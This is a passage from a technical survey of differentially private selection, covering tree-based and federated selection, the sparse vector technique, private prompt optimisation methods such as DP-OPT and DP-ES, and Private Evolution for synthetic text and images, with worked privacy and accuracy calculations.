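| 100 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 14 |

With 10,000 validation records, the tree's bound for a million candidates is only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Releasing all million noisy scores at this ρ would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 records to each one.

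The tree's bound is close to exact for some sets of losses. If the better half is ahead by five records at every fork among 1,024 checkpoints, each of the ten turns has a 21 percent chance of being wrong, and each wrong turn adds five records to the loss. The expected loss is 10.7 records. On the same losses, the exponential mechanism's expected loss is 0.3 records, because few checkpoints are near the top. If instead one checkpoint leads and the other 1,023 are all five records behind, the expected losses are much closer, at 4.6 records for the tree and 4.4 for the exponential mechanism.

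For counts under the add-or-remove convention, the query does not need the factor ½, and dropping it halves the tree's error. The exponential mechanism improves by the same factor, so the comparison does not change.

### Making a gap by discarding candidates

In November 2025, Leeman and Manurangsi answered Steinke's question with an algorithm that comes close to log m. It relies on the tree being much more accurate when one candidate is clearly ahead. If the leader is g records ahead, the exact query value at every fork on its path has magnitude at least g/2, so the walk reaches the leader unless the noise exceeds g/2 at one of those k forks. The noise has a standard deviation of √k, so a lead somewhat larger than √k is enough.

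For 1,024 checkpoints at ρ = 1/2, their formula requires a lead of 25 records for a 95 percent chance of success. Calculating the Gaussian tails directly lowers this to 16. The exponential mechanism needs a lead of 10.

Many sets of candidates have no such leader, so the algorithm creates one by discarding candidates at random. In a typical hard case, about 2^i candidates are within i records of the best, for every i up to k. If the algorithm keeps each candidate with probability 2^(−√k), the best one survives with that probability. About 2^√k others are within √k records of it, and on average one of them survives, so the chance that none does is about 37 percent. A little more than one subset in every 3·2^√k therefore has a leader √k records ahead.

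The algorithm draws enough subsets to include at least one such subset, then has to find it privately. This is another selection problem, with subsets in place of checkpoints, but the logarithm of the number of subsets is only about √k instead of k. The error is therefore also of order √k, apart from smaller factors, and a slightly larger gap can make up for it. The algorithm solves this smaller problem in the same way, by drawing random collections of subsets, and repeats the process until the problem is small enough for the tree. For m = 2^10,000, it draws 2^299 subsets and passes them directly to the tree.

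A useful subset needs both a large gap and a leader that is not far worse than the best candidate overall. Its loss is therefore half the larger of two numbers, both of which must be low for the subset to score well. The first is the amount by which the subset's best candidate falls short of the overall best, minus a fixed allowance. The second is the negative of the gap. One patient can change either number by at most 2, so the loss has sensitivity 1 and counts as a legitimate query.

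The right subset size depends on how the losses are spread. The proof sorts the candidates by loss and, among ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, picks the rank 2^i that minimizes the loss minus iξ, where ξ is a fixed step. The candidate at that rank has a loss at most iξ above the best. At any later rank 2^j, the loss is at least (j − i)ξ higher than at rank 2^i.

A random subset of the right size has a small chance of containing exactly one of the first 2^i candidates and none of the others up to rank 2^(i+√k). When it does, its best candidate leads the rest of the subset by at least √k·ξ. The right size depends on i, which is unknown, so the algorithm draws each subset's size at random from the powers of two. Each subset then meets the condition with probability at least 2^(−2√k), and 2^(3√k−1) subsets almost always include one that does.

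The leader of that subset can be as much as kξ worse than the overall best, which is the main source of the algorithm's final error. The step ξ has to grow only as a power of log k, so the expected error is of order

log m · (log log m)^11 / √ρ.

Choosing the subset uses four fifths of the privacy budget ρ, and the final walk through the subset uses the rest. This gives a small error with high probability. To bound the average error as well, Leeman and Manurangsi also run the plain tree on all the candidates and compare the two winners with one more noisy query. Each of the three steps then gets a third of the budget.

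### The gain is theoretical

As written, the algorithm uses the plain tree whenever m is at most 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹. No developer has that many checkpoints. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about that many possible 60-token prompts, but nobody could score them all. In the version published at the FORC conference in 2026, Leeman and Manurangsi add that the running time is nearly linear in m.

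With the constants as printed, the new bound drops below the tree's only when log₂ m is around 10⁵⁹, which is also far beyond the threshold of 2^1000. Leeman and Manurangsi did not try to optimise the exponent of 11 and suspect that a slightly different algorithm could bring it close to 2. They do not see how to remove the log log m factor completely with their technique, so an exact match with the exponential mechanism remains open. They also leave open how to choose from an infinite set of candidates, which the exponential mechanism can handle.

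The same problem with Laplace noise, which would give pure differential privacy, is further from a solution. The tree's error is then of order (log m)². Subsets help less because Laplace noise has heavier tails, so a leader needs a larger gap. In the FORC version, Leeman and Manurangsi estimate that their technique could at best reach (log m)^1.5, up to smaller factors. Steinke finds the contrast with Gaussian noise puzzling, since the exponential mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy and weakening the guarantee does not allow a smaller error.

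### When the records stay on people's devices

The tree requires the server to compute the exact lowest loss in each half before adding noise. In a federated system, the records stay on people's phones and the server receives only noisy sums. Asi and colleagues studied how well a developer can select under this restriction. In each query, every phone computes a vector of Euclidean length at most 1 from its own record, and the developer sees the sum of these vectors plus Gaussian noise. The developer can make any number of queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, as long as their zCDP parameters add up to at most ρ.

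Asi and colleagues proved that selection then needs on the order of √(m/ρ) users, or √m/ε for a fixed δ. With direct access to the records, log(m)/ε is enough.

The proof uses an easier task than selection. Either every checkpoint is right for a random half of the users, or one unknown checkpoint is right for all of them, and the developer has only to tell which case holds. The key step moves the noise from the total to the individual phones. If each of n phones adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²/n to its own numbers, the noise on the total still has variance σ². The developer can therefore do anything with the individually noisy messages that they could do with noisy sums. A single message has n times less noise variance than the total, so its privacy parameter is nρ instead of ρ.

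To tell the two cases apart, the messages must carry some information about each of the m checkpoints, since any of them could be the special one. The total information must therefore be of order m. A privacy loss of nρ per user limits the information about that user's record to nρ, so n users together provide at most n²ρ. Hence n²ρ must be at least of order m, which gives the bound.

This is consistent with the tree's much smaller error, because most of the tree's queries are not sums over users. For example, suppose there are two users and two checkpoints. Checkpoint 1 is wrong only for the first user, and checkpoint 2 only for the second. The lowest total loss is 1, but each user's own lowest loss is 0, so adding those up gives 0. The best checkpoint in a half depends on everybody's records, so no phone can compute its share of the answer alone.

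Only the tree's last query, which compares two single checkpoints, is a sum over users. A developer could run a knockout tournament using only such comparisons, but it would take m − 1 comparisons instead of log₂ m queries, and splitting the privacy budget among them would bring back noise of order √m.

The restriction to Gaussian queries matters more as the number of candidates, m, grows. For 100 checkpoints, √m is only 10, and adding noise to every score is adequate with thousands of users. For a million candidates, √m is 1,000, while ln m is about 14.

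### Paying only for a yes

Asi and colleagues propose adding one operation to federated systems. It is based on the sparse vector technique, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2009. The developer asks a series of questions of the form "is this sum above this threshold?" The series ends at the first yes and counts against the privacy budget once, however many answers are no.

The standard version adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold once and fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to each sum. The privacy proof is the same as for the ex-post search of Ghazi and colleagues, with the threshold and the selected sum each accounting for ε/2 of the total ε. With probability 1 − β, all answers to K questions are correct to within (8/ε)·ln(2K/β), so the error grows only logarithmically with K.

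According to *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), the name "sparse vector" comes from an earlier algorithm for releasing a list of numbers that are mostly zero. The book-keeping is easy to get wrong. At least six variants had supposed privacy proofs, and four of those proofs later turned out to contain mistakes.

Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, showed that variants that continue after a yes answer without using more of the privacy budget are not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Researchers had used such variants to choose features for machine learning and to generate synthetic data.

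Checkpoints 12 and 40 from the first example show how such a method can fail. They have equal counts without the last patient, and adding that patient puts checkpoint 40 one ahead. The developer could ask thousands of times whether each count is above the same noisy threshold, with fresh noise on the count each time. The threshold's noise is the same for both checkpoints, so it cannot hide a difference between them, and the fresh noise averages out. If checkpoint 40 gets a clearly larger share of yes answers, the patient was in the file. In the correct version, every yes uses some of the privacy budget, so this attack soon exhausts it.

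*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) addresses such errors with a machine-checked proof of pure differential privacy for a version in which the developer fixes all the questions in advance.

### Choosing by lowering a threshold

A developer can select a checkpoint using only threshold questions. They start with a threshold equal to the number of users, which is the highest possible score, and ask about each checkpoint in turn. If all the answers are no, they lower the threshold by 1 and repeat. They select the first checkpoint that gets a yes. The search contains only one yes, so it satisfies pure ε-differential privacy.

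For 100 checkpoints, 10,000 users and ε = 1, the search can take a million questions. The accuracy formula guarantees a loss of at most about 280 records with probability 95 percent, compared with 15 for the exponential mechanism. The typical loss is much smaller than that guarantee. While the noisy threshold is above every score, a checkpoint r records behind the leader is e^(−r/4) times as likely as the leader to get a yes. The factor for the exponential mechanism is e^(−r/2), so the search behaves roughly like an exponential mechanism with half the ε.

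This agrees with *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016), which found that the exponential mechanism is more accurate than the threshold search whenever the developer knows all the questions in advance. The threshold search is useful when no server can run the exponential mechanism directly on the records.

Binary search needs far fewer queries. Each round tests whether any checkpoint scores above the middle of the range that could still contain the best score, and keeps the upper or lower half. Asi and colleagues give each round a third more of the privacy budget ε than the one before. Early rounds can tolerate more noise because an error in an early round halves in every later round. Dividing ε equally among the rounds would instead multiply the error by about log n.

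The table compares the guarantees for a million candidates and ten million users, at ε = 1 and a probability of 95 percent. The first method also needs δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Number of questions | Bound on the loss, in users |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on all scores at once | One list of a million sums | 35,000 |
| Lowering the threshold by 1 each time | Up to 10 trillion | 540 |
| Binary search with growing budgets | Up to 24 million | 7,900 |

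All three bounds are below half a percentage point of accuracy. But with only 10,000 users and 100 checkpoints, the bound for the binary search is about 4,200 users, which is too large to be useful. The constants in the proofs are large, so the real losses are probably much smaller.

Asi and colleagues also designed a search in which the expected number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates. It finds the best score in a random sample of the candidates, sets a threshold slightly above that score, and queries every candidate once. Few candidates can exceed the threshold, and the search continues among those that do. The expected error is of order log(mn)/ε, the same order as for the exponential mechanism if n is at most some fixed power of m.

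Like Leeman and Manurangsi's algorithm, this one has a condition that real problems do not meet. The sampling step runs only if the number of users is at least 2⁶⁴ times the basic error, which is more people than there are on Earth. Otherwise the algorithm goes straight to a 64-round binary search, which takes up to 64 questions per candidate.

Asi and colleagues considered adding selection as the new operation, but chose threshold questions because they are easier to build securely. One option is to run them in a protected part of a server's processor. This hardware could also run the exponential mechanism, but the privacy guarantee would then depend on more code. The threshold test takes a few lines and stores only one secret number, the noise on the threshold. Another option is to split each phone's data between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. Finding the highest of m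 hidden scores this way requires many encrypted comparisons and a different circuit for each m. A threshold question always requires the same single comparison, and the developer can use the yes and no answers to run the rest of the search outside the secure computation.

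## Choosing a prompt with private examples, 2023 to 2026

A prompt is text that gives a language model instructions before each input. To get a better prompt, developers often show a language model examples of the task with correct answers and have it draft instructions that fit them. Private examples, such as patients' messages, can end up in the draft. *DP-OPT* (2023) includes prompts written this way that repeat training examples word for word. Telling the model to keep the examples secret did not prevent this. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) found that soft prompts, which are lists of numbers tuned by gradient descent, also leak private data.

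A prompt written without the private examples cannot repeat them. It is a fixed candidate, like a checkpoint trained on public text. Using the private examples to choose among 18 such prompts reveals at most about 4.2 bits about them, however long the prompts are. But whoever writes the prompts has to guess what the task needs.

Developers can also tune a soft prompt privately with PromptDPSGD, a version of DP-SGD. This requires access to the model's gradients, which commercial providers usually do not give.

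### Building a prompt from private votes

DP-OPT lets the private examples influence the wording of the prompt. The developer runs a small language model locally to write the prompt, then uses that prompt with a larger model owned by someone else. The larger model's provider never receives the examples used for tuning.

The small model writes the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the developer divides the examples into disjoint groups and runs the model once on each group. Each run votes for a next token. One example can change only one vote, as in PATE, because the groups don't overlap. A method called LimitedDomain then adds Gumbel noise to the counts of the leading tokens and releases the token with the highest noisy count only if that count also exceeds a noisy threshold. The threshold is needed because the list of leading tokens is itself private.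 The developer appends the released token to the prompt and repeats the process.

Each round of voting adds to the privacy loss, which grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. In *DP-ES*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 90 rounds in one run of their own version of DP-OPT. If each round is an exponential-mechanism choice with parameter ε₀, it satisfies ε₀²/8-zCDP, and keeping the total for all 90 rounds to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ limits ε₀ to 0.043. A token then needs a lead of 137 votes over a single rival to win 95 percent of the time, and a file of 200 records can supply at most 200 votes per round. At a total of ε = 8, a lead of 19 votes is enough.

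After generating several prompts, DP-OPT chooses one with the exponential mechanism, using separate validation records. If those records come from different people than the records used to generate the prompts, the privacy losses from generating and choosing are not added together.

*DP-OPT* reports its results at ε = 8 beside those of an unoptimised prompt. This comparison matters because some of the prompts the method produced only repeat the initial instruction. These prompts leak very little, but the private examples have not improved them.

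### Rewriting whole prompts without seeing the data

DP-ES, published in October 2026, never shows the private records to the model that writes the prompts. It follows the design of Private Evolution, an earlier method for generating synthetic data. *Differentially Private Simple Genetic Algorithms* (Humphries and Kerschbaum, 2023) had already proposed evolutionary search for private selection, partly because it tolerates noisy scores.

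The search starts from the prompt "Answer the following question carefully." A language model rewrites it into six versions. For each version, the developer draws a random batch of 10 from the 200 private records, measures the share of correct answers, and adds Gaussian noise to that share. The model then writes the next six versions from the two with the highest noisy scores. After three rounds, the developer releases the prompt with the highest noisy score from any round.

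By default, the method also adds Gumbel noise before it picks the parents. This step and the rewriting are post-processing, so only the scoring uses privacy budget. But the method must score every new prompt, which limits the number of useful rewrites. For at most 18 scores, Liu and colleagues calculate ε ≤ 0.71 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

They tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.2 on four public datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. BANKING77 contains bank customers' requests to classify. Alpaca contains open-ended instructions, and another model grades the responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first three datasets and the grade in percent for Alpaca. The ± figures are standard deviations across 30 runs for the two private methods on GSM8K and across three runs on the other tasks.

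| Task | Search without privacy | DP-OPT, adapted | DP-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.0 ± 0.9 | 49.5 ± 28.5 | 88.1 ± 3.2 |
| MedQA | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.5 ± 12.0 | 99.7 ± 0.5 |
| BANKING77 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| Alpaca | 91.7 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

DP-ES has a clear advantage only on GSM8K. MedQA is nearly saturated, and the two private methods are about equal on the other tasks. The DP-OPT column comes from an adaptation for API-only models, and Liu and colleagues say it does not reproduce the original exactly. The adaptation also ran at ε = 1, while the original used ε = 8.

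Liu and colleagues attribute DP-OPT's instability to the fact that it builds a prompt token by token and cannot revise earlier tokens. In one logged run, 21 of 33 candidate prompts had lost the placeholder that marks where the question goes. But the evaluation program adds the question when the placeholder is missing, and that run reached 91 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for DP-ES with the same random seed. The explanation is plausible, but this run does not confirm it.

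The two methods also protect different things. DP-ES sends the private records to the model's provider for scoring, so the developer has to trust the provider. Its privacy guarantee covers only what someone could learn from the released prompt.

Liu and colleagues also ran DP-ES on 200 invented customer profiles and found none of the 1,200 names, addresses and other personal details in the final prompt. A non-private control prompt contained 40 of them. However, the model that wrote the control was given the raw profiles and told to include them, while the model in DP-ES never saw them, so the test would have come out the same way without noise on the scores.

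### How much the noisy scores could contribute

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 1.0. If one prompt is ten percentage points better than another, the difference between their noisy scores averages 0.1 and has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the better prompt ranks higher only 53 percent of the time. Even a prompt that is always right ranks below one that is always wrong 24 percent of the time. If one of six prompts is ten points better than the other five, which are equally good, it gets the highest score about 19 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random choice.

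The highest of 18 Gaussian noise values is 1.82 standard deviations above zero on average. A prompt with a true accuracy of 88 percent would typically win with a noisy score of about 2.7, or 270 percent. Ordinary prompt searches have a milder form of this problem. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, scoring each prompt by its accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average by chance alone.

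How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true accuracies and σ that of the noise. If both are roughly Gaussian, the true accuracy of the best-scoring prompt among 18 exceeds the average by

1.82·s²/√(s² + σ²).

The choice in DP-ES is nearly random, so the spread of 3.2 points across its 30 runs is a reasonable guess for s. With σ = 1.0, the expected gain from the final choice is then 0.2 points, compared with 5.8 points for a choice without noise. Each of the two earlier choices of parents could add about 0.1 points more.

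The small spread also suggests that the results are stable because the rewriting model does not often produce useless prompts. If it did, many of them would get through with scores this noisy, and some of the 30 runs would have failed badly.

In an ablation with five seeds each, accuracy was 88.8 ± 3.4 percent with the extra Gumbel noise and 88.6 ± 2.9 percent without it. This would be expected if the ranking is already mostly noise, although five runs would not reveal a difference of a point or two. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of prompts per round. Three prompts over four rounds gave 78.5 percent, six over three rounds gave 86.5, and nine and twelve over two rounds each gave 82.0. They conclude that six is the best balance, but they report no spread for these figures. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation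 of 4.5, so this comparison is weak evidence for any of the settings.

Much of the noise was unnecessary for the stated ε. The sampling bound that Liu and colleagues used applies to any mechanism and is loose for this one. A record enters a given batch with probability 0.05 and can then move the score by 0.1 standard deviations of the noise, which averages to 0.005 across batches. Over 18 scores this adds up to roughly √18 × 0.005 = 0.021. Using this value as the μ of Gaussian differential privacy gives an ε of about 0.06. The released prompt is therefore much better protected than the stated ε implies, but the added noise makes the scores nearly useless to the developer.

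Scoring each prompt on all 200 records would use the privacy budget better, because one record would then change a score by at most 0.005. By the standard zCDP formula, 18 such scores satisfy ε = 0.71 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with noise of only 0.15, and a prompt that is ten points better would win 69 percent of comparisons. This would take 3,600 model calls instead of 180, but 3,600 is still fewer than three passes through the GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems.

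### The comparison that is missing

The simplest way to measure what the private scores contribute is to replace them with random numbers. The search would still rewrite prompts for three rounds, but it would never read the private records, so ε would be 0. Liu and colleagues do not report such a run in the main text or the appendices, nor do they report the accuracy of the initial prompt. Without these two baselines, the results cannot rule out that the 88.1 percent on GSM8K comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-V3.2 and the model that rewrites the prompts. The results show that DP-ES finds good prompts more reliably than the adapted DP-OPT, but not that it learned anything from the 200 records.

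Other studies suggest that such baselines can be strong. *promptolution* (2025) compares optimisers without privacy and reports 78.1 percent on GSM8K for unoptimised prompts. The best optimiser added up to 15 points, while another brought no substantial improvement. The starting point depends on the model, so subtracting 78.1 from 88.1 does not give DP-ES's gain. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) found that randomly drawn strings of words could match earlier state-of-the-art prompts, mainly on text classification.

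*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) proposes a control for prompt optimisers in general, in which a fixed model writes prompts and the one that scores best on validation data is kept. On classification tasks, this came within half a point of a method that also trains the writing model by reinforcement learning, at about a third of the cost. More complex methods still did better on some reasoning and open-ended tasks. Chen's control still includes selection, which needs its own control when the noise is as large as in DP-ES.

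Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a local copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three seeds per method, and the results add to the doubt. On GSM8K, DP-ES reached 53.8 percent accuracy, DP-OPT 37.4, the search without privacy 26.2 and PromptDPSGD 20.0. The search without privacy had exact feedback but did far worse than DP-ES, whose scores were almost pure noise, so the use of private data can hardly explain the ranking. The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's GSM8K accuracy as 91.6 percent. All four methods fell far short of that, perhaps because the prompts or the answer-checking program did not suit the model's output format.

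### One choice among fixed prompts

A simpler design uses the exponential mechanism. The developer has a language model write all 18 prompts in advance, scores each on all 200 records, and makes one private choice at ε = 0.71. By the bound from 2021, the chosen prompt's expected score is at most (2/0.71)·ln 18, or 8.1 records, below the best prompt's, which is about 4 percentage points. This design also satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0).

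The typical result is better than the bound. If the accuracies of the 18 prompts have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as above, the best prompt is about 5.8 points above the average, and the exponential mechanism gains about 4.5 points over the average. Some of this gain would disappear on new questions, because an accuracy of 88 percent measured on 200 records has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gain is still far larger than the 0.2 points from the final choice in DP-ES.

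Writing 100 prompts instead of 18 raises the bound on the accuracy loss only from 4.1 to 6.5 points, and the best of 100 is likely to be better than the best of 18.

In DP-ES, the prompts in the second and third rounds depend on earlier scores, so the 18 prompts are not all fixed in advance. A developer can keep the three rounds by running the exponential mechanism in each, but must split the privacy budget among them. If each round gets a third of ε = 0.71, choosing one of six prompts has an expected loss of at most 7.6 points, and choosing two parents per round would increase the loss. Adaptive rounds are worthwhile only if rewriting a good prompt improves accuracy by more than the extra noise reduces it.

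## Choosing generated text and images with private data, 2023 to 2026

A developer choosing a prompt needs only one, but a synthetic version of the patients' messages requires thousands of outputs that together should resemble the real messages. The developer can use the private messages either to choose among finished samples or to influence each token as a model generates it.

### Voting for the nearest sample

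Private Evolution chooses among finished samples and trains no model. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, introduced it for images. It needs a public model that can generate random samples and make variations of a given sample. Each round has the same steps:

1. The model supplies a set of samples. In the first round these are random.
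2. For each private record, the developer finds the most similar sample and gives it one vote.
3. The developer adds Gaussian noise to every sample's vote count.
4. The developer draws samples at random in proportion to the noisy counts.
5. The model makes variations of the drawn samples, and these enter the next round.

Similarity here means a short distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from each image. Shifting an object slightly changes many pixels but should hardly change the embedding.

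Adding or removing one record changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 for any number of samples. If one record is replaced instead, the sensitivity is √2, as for the votes in PATE. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) describes the same one-vote rule for tables, where replacing a record either leaves its vote in place or moves it. For T rounds with noise σ, the total privacy loss is the same as for a single Gaussian query with noise σ/√T.

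Suppose the developer runs ten rounds on 10,000 messages, with a total of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 13 votes, whether there are 100 samples or a million. The √m limit on selection by noisy sums does not apply, because each record votes for only one sample. If every patient scored every sample, as with checkpoints, 1,000 samples would need noise with a standard deviation of about 420.

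But the votes also spread out across the samples. With 1,000 samples, each gets ten votes on average, while the largest of 1,000 noise values is typically about 43. Only samples with several times the average number of votes reliably stand out. Lin and colleagues therefore apply a threshold to the noisy counts, so that the many samples with little support do not outweigh the rest.

The model's provider sees only samples that come from noisy counts, never the private data, so the guarantee also holds against the provider. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) lists this as an advantage because the developer does not have to trust the provider. In DP-ES, by contrast, Liu and colleagues send the private records to the provider. The guarantee does not cover the public model's training data. If a hospital once posted its records online, the model may already be able to reproduce them.

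### Results on images

Lin and colleagues tested Private Evolution on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using a generator trained on the public ImageNet collection. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the features of real and generated images, where lower is better. Private Evolution reached an FID of 7.9 at ε = 0.67 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier method, which fine-tuned an image generator with DP-SGD, needed ε = 32 for the same quality.

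Private Evolution did worse when the private images looked nothing like the public ones. With 302,436 microscope images of lymph nodes as the private data, a cancer classifier trained on the synthetic images was right 80.3 percent of the time at ε = 10, compared with 91.1 percent for DP fine-tuning and 50 percent for guessing. Fine-tuning can change what a generator produces, while Private Evolution has to find suitable images among those the generator already produces. These ε values exclude the privacy loss from tuning the method's settings, as was usual in earlier work on synthetic data.

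### Results on text

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted the method to text and called their version Aug-PE. A language model makes variations by paraphrasing a sample or filling in blanks in it. Aug-PE keeps the samples with the most votes instead of drawing at random, and carries them into the next round along with their variations.

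Xie and colleagues measured the quality of the synthetic text by training small models on it and testing them on real text. The synthetic text consisted of 5,000 Yelp reviews, 2,000 OpenReview peer reviews and 2,000 PubMed-style medical abstracts. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPT-3.5 wrote the samples for the first three columns, and the last column is for GPT-2-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned with DP-SGD.

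| Task | No private data | Aug-PE without noise | Aug-PE, ε = 1 | DP fine-tuning, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, star rating | 62.3 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Yelp, type of business | 73.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| OpenReview, research area | 34.4 | 45.4 | 41.9 | 38.6 |
| OpenReview, recommendation | 42.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 32.1 |
| PubMed, next word | 29.7 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

The DP-ES results have no control like the one in the first column. At ε = 1, private votes added 7.5 points for research areas and 4.5 for star ratings, but only 0.4 for PubMed medical abstracts. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 without private data did better than the fine-tuned GPT-2-Large, so most of Aug-PE's lead there comes from the stronger generator. When both methods used GPT-2-Large, Aug-PE reached 25.1 percent on PubMed and DP fine-tuning reached 28.9 percent.

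Aug-PE uses much less compute than DP fine-tuning. Generating 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2-Large took 27 GPU-hours with one variation per sample, compared with 1,771 for fine-tuning. Aug-PE also works with models whose owners do not release the parameters.

### How a minority can disappear

The vote counts do not show which samples resemble each other, so the synthetic data can lose a whole group of records. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) gives an example with two very different groups, one of which contains 70 percent of the records. The developer wants three synthetic samples and starts with two from the majority and one from the minority, which is about the right mix.

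The model makes two variations of each sample. If the votes within each group split evenly, the four majority variations get 17.5 percent of the votes each and the two minority variations get 15 percent each. Keeping the top three drops both minority variations, even without noise, and the minority cannot return if variations always stay within their group.

Drawing samples in proportion to the votes only delays the problem. If the majority has 70 percent of the votes, all three draws come from it with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent. Over five rounds, the minority disappears with probability 84 percent. A set of three samples is unusually small, and such chance losses are much rarer in larger sets, but a small patient group can have few samples even in a large set.

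McMillan and colleagues proposed a different selection step. It discards samples whose noisy counts fall below a threshold, then picks a set that lies as close as possible to all the votes, so leaving out a distant group worsens the fit. They proved that the step finds every well-separated group whose size is at least of order √n, up to smaller factors and at a fixed ε, provided that the first round already includes a sample fairly near each group. On medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, the new step was about as good as Aug-PE's ranking overall and covered more of the real data when ε was large; random drawing covered the least.

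Private Evolution has less theory behind it in the form developers use. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) notes that the original convergence proof covers only a theoretical variant. General worst-case bounds are almost useless for text because the error shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records and d is the number of embedding dimensions. With d = 128, halving the error would take 2¹²⁸ times as many records.

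McMillan and colleagues show that the dimension of what the generator can produce may replace d in the bound, if the generator's variations move towards the private data often enough. They measured an effective dimension of about 15 for text generators. If the dimension in the bound were also 15, halving the bound would still take about 33,000 times as many records, so the theory only partly explains why the method works with thousands of records.

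### Apple's poll of devices

In 2025, Apple described a deployed system of this kind for improving features that write or summarise emails. Apple first generates many synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis the next day, without looking at anyone's email. It sends the embeddings of these messages to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and reports which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which messages devices report most often and can make variations of them for another round, for instance by replacing tennis with soccer.

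The emails never leave the device, and the reports carry no IP address or account identifier. In a poll about custom emoji, a device sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one, and Apple describes the email protections as very similar. A user therefore has to trust the device's software to randomise the answer, but does not have to send the server a true one.

Randomising on each device requires many more people than adding noise to the total. In the simplest scheme for 1,000 messages, a device with ε = 4 reports its true choice with probability 5.2 percent and each other message with probability 0.095 percent. Among 10,000 devices, a message that is no device's closest match gets about 10 reports by chance. A message that is the closest match for 500 devices gets about 35 reports and stands out, but one that is the closest match for 100 gets about 15, which could easily be noise.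 Apple likewise says its emoji poll can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

Apple used the system for email in test versions of its software and planned to extend it to email summaries. Its account gives neither ε nor the number of devices, so outsiders cannot calculate how strong the protection is.

### How sampling a token can protect privacy

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and then draws the next token at random. With logits z_i, the softmax rule draws token i with probability

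exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ),

where τ is the temperature. A low temperature makes the model choose the top token almost every time, and a high one makes the choice more random. This is the formula of the exponential mechanism, with logits as scores and 1/τ in place of ε/(2Δ). Solving for ε gives

ε = 2Δ/τ.

The randomness that makes ordinary generated text varied can also protect privacy if one record can change the logits only a little. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) limit each record's influence by averaging logits across many prompts. They run the model on B prompts, each containing one private record and a request for similar text. They shift and clip each list of logits so that every value lies between −c and c, average the lists, and draw one token from the result. They then append that token to all B prompts.

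Adding a record adds a number between −c and c to the sum for each token. The developer always divides by the planned B, even if the actual number of records is slightly different. Each average therefore changes by at most c/B, and

ε = 2c/(Bτ) for each token.

Replacing a record can change its contribution from −c to c, which doubles both the sensitivity and ε.

With c = 10, τ = 1 and a single record, ε is 20 for one token, which is almost no protection. With τ = 2 and 100 records, ε falls to 0.1. Raising the temperature further would lower ε, but Amin and colleagues found that the text degenerated at τ = 2.25. In practice, most of the protection has to come from using more records (a larger B), and each extra record requires another run of the model for every token.

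Adding noise to the whole list of token probabilities would work much worse than revealing only the chosen tokens, which are all the text contains. In a setting where Amin and colleagues obtained good text, Gaussian noise with the same zCDP guarantee has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every probability. They calculate that, with this much noise, the chance of generating 30 tokens without a mistake would be below 1 percent even if the model assigned probability 1 to the correct token every time.

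### The cost of 500 tokens

Suppose each synthetic message has 500 tokens, each with ε = 0.1. Basic composition gives a total of 50. By the ε²/8 rule for the exponential mechanism, one token satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.1²/8 = 0.00125, and 500 tokens have ρ = 0.625. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard conversion gives

ε = 0.625 + 2√(0.625 · ln 10⁶) ≈ 6.5.

If each message is generated from 100 records, a file of 10,000 patients is enough for 100 messages. The total ε for all 100 messages stays at 6.5 because the groups of records don't overlap. If all the messages came from the same 100 patients, ε would be about 121.

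Lowering the total to ε = 1 requires an ε of about 0.017 per token. At the same temperature and clipping, that takes about 600 records per message, so the file is enough for only 16 messages. With Private Evolution, in contrast, the developer can ask the model for any number of further variations of the final samples without additional privacy loss.

### Private text in practice, 2024 and 2025

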